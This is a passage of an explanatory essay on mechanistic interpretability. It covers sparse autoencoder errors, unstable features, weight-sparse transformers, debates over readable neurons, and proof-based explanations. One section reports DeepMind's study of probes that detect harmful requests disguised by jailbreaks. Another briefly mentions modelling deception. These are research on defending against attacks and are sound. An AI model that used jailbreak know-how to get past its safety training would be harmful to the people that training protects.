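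Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these two kinds of error in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They tested how well a linear function of the activation $x$ could predict the error, $x - \hat{x}$. If the dictionary lacks a direction that the model uses, the error will contain that direction whenever $x$ does, and a linear function can predict that part of the error. Linear functions predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72% across autoencoders.

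The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that it contains features too rare for a small dictionary to include. The rest, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was the same. If this holds for larger dictionaries, adding features will not remove the nonlinear error. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error also reconstructed it less well, and found less interpretable features, than those trained on the predictable part.

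*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a similar split in autoencoders trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller error than general-purpose autoencoders for the same model, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. Specialising apparently let them learn features that a general dictionary had left out, but did little to reduce the rest of the error.

The nonlinear part of the error could be noise. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain some components with little or no structure, which an autoencoder can hardly compress. When they trained autoencoders on random noise, the error fell far more slowly with autoencoder size than it did on GPT-2's activations. But leaving out noise that the model ignores should do no harm, and Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error raised the model's loss in proportion to the size of the error, just as linear error did. So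 the model probably uses some of what the autoencoder misses, unless later layers work badly on activations that lack their usual noise.

Curved structure in the activations is another possible cause of the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges ages, temperatures, colours and days along smooth curves or surfaces, much as other models arrange numbers on a helix. Moving an activation from the centre for "Wednesday" towards the centre for "Thursday" gradually changed the model's answers, so the shape affects its output. An autoencoder has to build such a curve from straight directions. If it uses only a few at a time, it will only approximate the curve, and the error will depend on the position along the curve in a way that no linear function can predict. Nobody has shown how much of what the autoencoder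 misses in GPT-4 comes from any of these causes.

### Good reconstruction with different features

Even where an autoencoder reconstructs activations well, its features may not be the true ones, because several different sets of features can produce equally good reconstructions. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't check the autoencoder's features against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models.

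They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, and all four explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, the TopK design that OpenAI had used, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but a similar design, BatchTopK, recovered only three of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The test shows that a fairly good reconstruction can consist almost entirely of the wrong features. It may exaggerate the problem, because autoencoders for real models often explain more of the variance than these did.

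The same team also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while preventing them from learning properly. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as normal ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit what the model knows. The restriction was fairly loose, since it allowed up to 36% of a direction's squared length to differ from the random start. Even so, a good score on the standard tests evidently doesn't confirm that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

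Another check is to train an autoencoder twice on the same data and compare the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and the two shared only 30% of them.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how quickly reconstruction and features settle down as the amount of training data grows. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one's features with those of a reference trained on 500 million. A feature counted as shared if both its encoder direction and its decoder direction closely resembled those of the same reference feature (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). These are the results for two types of autoencoder on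 Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Features shared, BatchTopK | Features shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was often close to the reference from the start. In one ReLU configuration, the loss recovered was 99.3% after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. Part of this early convergence comes from the measure, because on the scale of the invented example those two scores would correspond to about 50% and 61% of the compute. The features differ far more than that, and sometimes their meaning changes. For one feature that responded to medical words, especially about cancer, the best match in the reference was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

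The disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks from these percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that reappear from run to run account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually, and mostly respond to rare details of wording. As a group, however, they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, so different runs seem to be dividing up the same region differently.

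If models represent some concepts as curved shapes, that would explain why different training runs of an autoencoder learn different features. Suppose a model represents the days of the week on a circle. One autoencoder might learn a feature for Monday and Tuesday, another for Wednesday and Thursday, and so on, while a second run groups Tuesday with Wednesday. Both could reconstruct the circle equally well without sharing any features. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should look for groups of features that together trace out a shape, and they recovered several such shapes by finding features that tend to occur together or to exclude each other. If they are right, an autoencoder's individual features are partly arbitrary ways of dividing up structures that are not themselves arbitrary. That would be good news for interpretability, but it would make a list of 16 million separate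 features a poor description of what GPT-4 represents.

### Detecting harmful requests

Even if autoencoders don't find a model's true features, they could find useful ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in a project it reported in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users who want help with something harmful, including those who disguise the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The hard part was to correctly classify new kinds of jailbreak and new kinds of harmless prompt that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

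The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features performed worse than ordinary linear probes on new kinds of prompt. The team had expected them to do better, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored over 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using the best single feature was much worse. Probes with about 20 features learned the training examples well but were clearly less reliable on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

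Other groups had similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes on a wide variety of datasets. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Because of these results and failures in other applications, Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still found the autoencoders useful for exploration. For example, one feature led them to discover that all the questions in their training set were in the harmless half, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks.

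Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test what people thought it did. Even if an autoencoder broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe using a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision had not rested on this experiment alone. The researcher added that a large gap on a task people care about still counts against the method, whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder failed to find it.

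Marks is right about the probes that use only a few features, but Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the complete reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored at most 0.0024 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.039 to 0.048 lower on new kinds. The reconstruction had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, though the loss hardly affected scores on familiar prompts. An average over ordinary text, such as the one behind the GPT-4 result, could hide many such losses.

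### Keeping a feature and explaining it

Even if the patched model performed as well as the original, most of GPT-4's workings would remain unexplained. Suppose that GPT-4 reads "The capital of Peru is" and that a feature for Lima is active five-sixths of the way through the network. If the reconstruction includes this feature, the patched model will still answer "Lima". But the earlier layers have already retrieved the capital, and the autoencoder doesn't show how. OpenAI's announcement likewise describes finding features at one point in the model as only one step towards interpreting it. Researchers would still have to find out how the model computes the features and how later layers use them.

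Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder of unlimited size has a separate feature for every possible activation and switches on only one at a time. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and score 100% on loss recovered and on the compute measure, but it would be useless as an explanation because it would only list all the states the model can be in. A high score is informative only if the dictionary is much simpler than what it describes and people can understand its entries.

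The team tried once to measure that understanding, using GPT-2 small. For each feature, a program wrote an explanation in the form of short token patterns with wildcards. The team then predicted the feature's activity from the explanation alone and rebuilt the residual stream from these predictions instead of the real activity. This explained more of the model than a description based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a weak baseline. The explanations varied widely in quality. One was right 97% of the time when it predicted that its feature would be active, and it caught 56% of the cases where the feature was active. For another, those figures were only 6% and 5%. The patterns were kept crude to limit the compute the test needed, so richer descriptions in English would probably do better. No one has published results from this stricter test on GPT-4, where OpenAI says many features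 have no clear pattern.

A programmer could write the autoencoder's two equations in a few lines of code, but not its 16 million directions or the layers that produce and use them. The transcoder graphs for Claude do connect features to one another, but each graph covers only one prompt and contains unexplained error terms. A learned dictionary may also be unnecessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

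## Models in which almost every part can be read

A sparse autoencoder breaks a trained model's activations into parts that people can label, but it misses some of what the model computes. Two recent projects try to make models readable without one. OpenAI trained small models with so few connections that a person can follow them one at a time, while Goodfire argues that the neurons of ordinary models are already readable. If either approach worked for every part of a capable model, researchers could find out whether understanding the parts is enough to understand what the model can do.

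### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

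A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads every entry in the residual stream, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of entries. A neuron that can read only a few entries would miss most of such a concept, so training tends to give each concept its own entry or neuron. The team could also make the models wider without adding nonzero weights, which left room for more concepts to have their own entry or neuron.

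To measure how simple the results were, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of parts that reached an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. It fixed every other part at its average value over ordinary code. This is more demanding than the original test of the IOI circuit, which used averages over similar sentences.

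The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models (ordinary models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed. So the circuits were both sufficient and necessary, at least for these tasks.

### Closing a string

A Python string can be enclosed in single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. The circuit that picks the closing mark has only nine connections. In the first step, two neurons read the token that opens the string. One is a detector, positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In the second step, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector's output as its key and the other neuron's output as its value. Its query is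 the same positive number whatever the last token is, so the head always attends to an opening mark.

With invented values of 1 for the detector and 6 for the query, the head would process `print("hi there` like this:

| Token | Detector | Type of mark | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| `("` | 1 | +1 | 99.3% |
| `hi` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| `there` | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The head's output is about +0.99, which promotes a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the output would be −0.99 and the model would close the string with a single mark. A programmer could write this procedure in one line, and Gao and colleagues' diagram shows all of it.

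Even this circuit explains only part of how the model closes strings. It selects which quotation mark to use, but a head with a constant query can't determine whether the string should end at this point. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Only some of these components respond exclusively to quotation marks across all kinds of code.

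### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with `]` or with `]]`, which is correct when one list is inside another. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, so it averages the output of an opening-bracket detector rather than counting brackets. A second head then compares this average with a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.20, so the model correctly writes `]]`. A flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.10, so the model writes `]`. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would be expected to write `]` by mistake. A comment with two stray brackets before a flat list could make the model wrongly write `]]`, because three brackets in 15 tokens average 0.20.

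Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the complete model. This is a better result than the accounts of arithmetic produced, since knowing which rules applied to a sum did not show whether the model would get it wrong. They also found that long lists caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the sparse model had not learned a peculiar method of its own.

The third circuit tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the name `current` to the position where the program defines the variable's value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the copied name to find that position and retrieve the type. This is very similar to the induction circuit, in which an earlier head also labels a position so that a later one can find it.

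The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. Even so, the bracket circuit had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### The cost of sparse weights

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of connections can be placed in more positions. The team has not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the 175 billion weights in GPT-3.

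Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better engineering could reduce this difference, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way, or to use the method to fully interpret an existing one.

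They hope instead to train a series of readable models up to GPT-3's level and learn from them what kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. They could also train a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. In a first test, they trained a sparse model along with learned translations between its activations and a small dense model's. When they changed the quote-type entry in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

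*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can also be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense model Pythia-70m.

But a small, readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a replication by Drori in which the circuits from weight-sparse models were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, the test on which the IOI circuit did badly. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training could then make every connection visible and still leave a circuit that nobody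 can summarise.

### The case that ordinary neurons are legible

The practical problem would largely disappear if dense models were readable without any special training. In October 2026, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued for the working hypothesis that they mostly are, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review.

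Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in an unrelated set of neurons, from which later layers could recover it. This became a standard example of superposition. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. The famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape that both share.

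He also retrained the network with architectural improvements that researchers have developed since, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version are. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks put unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, which predicts that the smallest versions would have the most confusing neurons.

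This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the hypothesis also covers concepts that a network represents by a combination of many neurons, and a neuron with a clear function of its own can still take part in such combinations. As *Media Monitor* reports, Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

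### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output in such a model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counts these two sides, or poles, separately:

| What the pole responds to | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% |

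The essay acknowledges that these figures depend on how an auditor decides whether a neuron has one job or two. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Both have a single job if the auditor ignores weak activations. Closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. Some neurons appear to have a second job only because the tools are poor. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated text because the software examined only the words before each activation, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next.

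Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think it detected two unrelated things.

The history explains this neuron, but "related" is a flexible word, and an imaginative auditor can find a link between almost any two things. The 90% is therefore not directly comparable with the results from 2023, when Anthropic gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability and researchers on an OpenAI project judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has also changed. Cammarata asks readers to treat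 the 90% as a rough guide.

### Whether the descriptions predict anything

A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, applies this test to a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

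For a third test, the team ablated a neuron and replaced its activity with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. When the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is the most informative because it measures how well the description can stand in for the neuron. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because text that activates a Colorado neuron is easy to distinguish from random text, which rarely mentions Colorado. A harder test would use passages about other states.

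Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But on the invented scale that related GPT-4's loss to compute, a rise of 2.9% would be like losing half of the training compute. Rare abilities may also depend on some of those weak activations.

The team also grouped each neuron's activations into modes by which other components caused them and which ones used the result. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers say that some neurons do have several unrelated functions. Grouping activations this way is a sounder basis for counting a neuron's functions than whether the texts that activate it look similar to a reader.

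### The reception

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that models are easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason for other groups to repeat the audit with fixed criteria, but it doesn't justify rejecting the results, especially as Arora and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about neurons.

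Several researchers outside Goodfire were unconvinced by the essay, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

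Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because they refer to different things. A neuron's label describes when it is active, but doesn't explain how the model combines a million such neurons to write a proof. If "inner workings" means how the neurons are combined, then the share that anyone understands is tiny. There is no agreed unit for measuring that share, so Hilton's number is best read as a way of saying how small it is.

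In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire results but compares them with the field's original purpose. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain unexpected harmful behaviour, and perhaps to anticipate it in models that did not yet exist. A description based on the texts that usually activate a neuron is least reliable in those cases, because the situation is new.

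### Readable parts with misleading connections

If every neuron or feature had a clear label, the next step would be to read the weights between them. A large positive weight from "Texas" to "Austin" should mean that the model uses "Texas" to predict "Austin". In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic tested how reliable such readings are, using a one-layer transformer with only 2.9 million parameters.

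They worked with virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one readable component on another through the residual stream. The virtual weight from an input token $a$ to an output token $b$ is

$$w_{a \to b} = u_b^{\top} e_a$$

where $e_a$ is the vector that $a$ adds to the stream and $u_b$ is the direction that raises the score of $b$. The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million such pairs. But each vector has only 256 entries, which means that about 2.1 million numbers have to determine all 16.8 million weights. Training can't set each one separately. If $u_b$ happens to point in roughly the same direction as $e_a$, the weight will be large even if the two tokens have nothing to do with each other. The researchers call such weights interference weights if they have no effect on the model's behaviour or make it worse.

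The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The path through the feed-forward block most strongly promotes "ATION", and the path through attention most strongly promotes "ely". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all the paths score fairly highly. Reading only the largest weights would therefore give a wrong idea of how the model makes this prediction.

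This example involves no doubtful features, because the meanings of input and output tokens are obvious. Similar problems occurred with features from a transcoder. One feature was active on line breaks in repetitive code. It got its signal through attention to nearby code, and the direct weights mainly kept it from becoming active on other kinds of blank space. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, which made it look like a detector of how far along a passage the model was, but a second set of position inputs almost exactly cancelled them.

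To separate useful weights from interference, the team measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse. The great majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

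Writing out every virtual weight turned the one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights, so removing 85% of them still leaves about 50 million. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better set of components would need far fewer connections, but they don't know what that set is.

This study suggests that even if Goodfire were entirely right about neurons, many of the weights between them may be accidental. Neurons with clear functions still have to pass information through a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing which connections matter on actual text, as Tigges and colleagues do, but then the explanation again depends on which texts they choose.

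### A chip that everyone understands

Neuroscientists face a similar question about whether complete data on the brain would let them understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried their field's methods on a system that people already understand at every level. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines that has 3,510 transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete wiring, which made it possible to simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

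They first removed transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. The remaining transistors affected only some of the games, because one game happened to need a part built from them during start-up when the others did not. Every program can use such parts, which include adders, so it would be a mistake to call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

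Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found some that were strongly related to it, much as neuroscientists find neurons that respond to light, but they knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors together recovered some real signals, including the chip's clock, but they thought that even this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

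Students of electrical engineering learn a satisfactory explanation of a processor, which has several levels. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses its arithmetic unit to change the numbers in its registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and the gates contain transistors. Most of this explanation doesn't mention individual transistors. The researchers knew exactly what each transistor does and what it connects to, but none of their methods identified the registers and adders from that information.

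### How far the comparison reaches

Brains are hard to experiment on, while researchers can run any experiment they like on a neural network. Jonas and Kording had the same freedom with their simulated chip, but access to every part was not enough to explain how it worked.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" was limited partly by its experiments. It deliberately used only standard methods from neuroscience and studied only three complicated behaviours. The paper points out that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The researchers could also have looked directly for an adder if they had known how the chip represents numbers and had been able to control its inputs. Interpretability researchers do this, for example, when they use activation patching to test what information a component carries.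 In the modular addition network and the bracket circuit, targeted experiments let researchers work out a procedure from the parts, and predictions based on that procedure were correct.

The comparison with transistors is also too pessimistic because neurons differ in what they do. If we know that a neuron responds to Colorado, we can partly infer its role in the model. We can't infer a transistor's role in the chip from a description of it, since every transistor on the chip does the same thing.

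In other respects, a language model is harder to understand. Engineers designed the 6502 in modules so that they could understand it, but nobody designed a transformer's weights. A transformer may have intermediate parts that correspond to registers and adders (function vectors are a possible example), but it may not have them for every capability. The successful cases all involve a simple task that a researcher could define beforehand. For an ability such as choosing a promising approach to a proof, no one knows which hypothesis to test.

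The 6502 chip is also separate from the programs it runs. Someone who understands the chip perfectly still has to read the code of *Donkey Kong* to explain how the game works. A language model's weights, by contrast, contain both the general machinery and everything the model has learned to do with it. Labels for neurons reveal a good deal about which concepts a model has learned, but the procedures that use those concepts are in the connections. Even a one-layer model has tens of millions of candidate connections left after the obvious noise is removed.

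## How long a complete explanation has to be

Even if every neuron and every useful connection in a large model had a clear label, the full explanation could be too long for anyone to read. Whether a person could hold it in mind depends on how much researchers can shorten it without leaving out what makes the model capable. They can measure this limit in very small networks.

### Explanations as proofs

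In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into mathematical proofs. Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy, such as a guarantee that the model is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs. They judged each proof by its length, measured as the computation needed to check it, and by how close its bound is to the model's real accuracy.

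"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies one-layer transformers, with a single attention head and no feed-forward blocks, trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, which is easy to describe. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

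An invented example shows how this shortens the proof. Suppose the head's score for any number is at least 3 higher than its score for the next number down. The largest number then gets the least attention when the other three are all just below it, and even then its share is

$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-3}} \approx 0.87$$

Suppose also that a number with all the attention would give the correct answer a lead of at least 10 over any other answer, and that each smaller number would favour a wrong answer by at most 20. The correct answer then always wins, because its lead is at least 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 20 = 6.1. Checking these assumptions requires reading two 64-by-64 tables, about 8,000 entries in all.

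Real networks are less regular. If the gap between 40 and 41 were only 0.5, a 41 alongside three 40s would get just 35% of the attention, and the argument would no longer guarantee the answer. The model might still be right, but the simplest proof has to give up on every input whose largest number is 41. There are $42^4 - 41^4 = 285{,}935$ of these. A more careful proof gives up on none of them, because it runs the model on the 20,174 that also contain a 40:

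| Proof | Work | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 16,777,216 runs | Exact |
| General argument | About 8,000 table entries | 98.3% |
| General argument plus the awkward cases | About 8,000 table entries and 20,174 runs | Exact |

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. Understanding the mechanism therefore greatly reduced the computation needed to guarantee some level of accuracy. But the most compact proofs guaranteed an accuracy far below the models' real accuracy.

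The main obstacle was unstructured error. Suppose an explanation describes 100 components well, but each differs from its description by up to 0.1. If these errors are random and independent, they will mostly cancel, and will typically add up to no more than about 1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all point the same way and add up to 10. A large model has far more components, so even a good description of each might not guarantee anything useful about the whole.

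### A network of 432 numbers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts estimates instead of proofs, so it can treat leftover errors as random. In 2026 it published AlgZoo, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand models completely. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a short vector $h$ in memory, which they update after each number $x$:

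$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + ux)$$

A final matrix turns $h$ into a score for each position. For lists of ten numbers and a memory of 16 entries, $W$ has 256 parameters, $u$ has 16 and the final matrix has 160, for a total of 432 parameters.

ARC's standard for an explanation is that it should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from the weights, at least as precisely as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. If the accuracy is 95%, then 10,000 random lists will give an estimate with a typical error of

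$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Sampling requires no understanding, so it is a reasonable thing to have to match.

When ARC released the networks, the largest that it considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. A substantial effort to understand the one with 432 had not succeeded. All its weights would fit on a single page, so length can't be the whole difficulty. Size doesn't reliably predict difficulty either, since the network that adds modulo 113 has hundreds of times as many parameters but was much easier to explain because of its regular structure.

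The standard is also much stricter than the ones researchers apply to language models. Someone can know roughly how a network finds the second-largest number and still be unable to calculate how often it fails, because the failures depend on the exact values of many weights. That rough understanding might be enough for someone who wants only the general method. But the results so far are discouraging if the aim is to explain everything a network does, because researchers could not fully explain even a network whose weights fit on a page.

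### The long tail

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large models have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, they reason, someone could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, people would have solved the problem long ago.

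Their more important argument is that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will omit these cases and leave much of the model's ability unexplained. It will also be least reliable where safety matters most, because unusual cases are often the dangerous ones.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the length of an explanation could grow. Imagine that a capability consists of a million separate rules, and that the tenth most common rule handles a tenth as many cases as the most common one, the hundredth handles a hundredth as many, and so on. Someone who wants to explain a given share of the cases needs this many rules:

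| Share of cases explained | Rules needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 750 |
| 90% | About 237,000 |
| 99% | About 866,000 |

In a system like this, researchers would make rapid progress at first and could easily think they were almost finished. Nobody knows whether the rules in language models have this distribution, but the circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. Reaching 95% faithfulness took 16 times as many connections as reaching 85%.

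Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past studies. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Both examples fit the long-tail argument, since each explanation worked for the cases the researchers had looked at but less well on others.

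The comparison of a terabyte with a paragraph is less convincing. Few people who reverse-engineer models expect an explanation to fit in a paragraph, and one could be much longer than that and still be far shorter than a terabyte. Part of a model's size also comes from the number of facts it stores. "Look up the state, then look up its capital" is a short explanation of a procedure, and it remains a good one however long the tables are. Judgement is harder to split into a short rule and a long table. If a model recognises a promising approach to a proof by weighing thousands of small considerations, those considerations are the procedure, and there may be no short rule.

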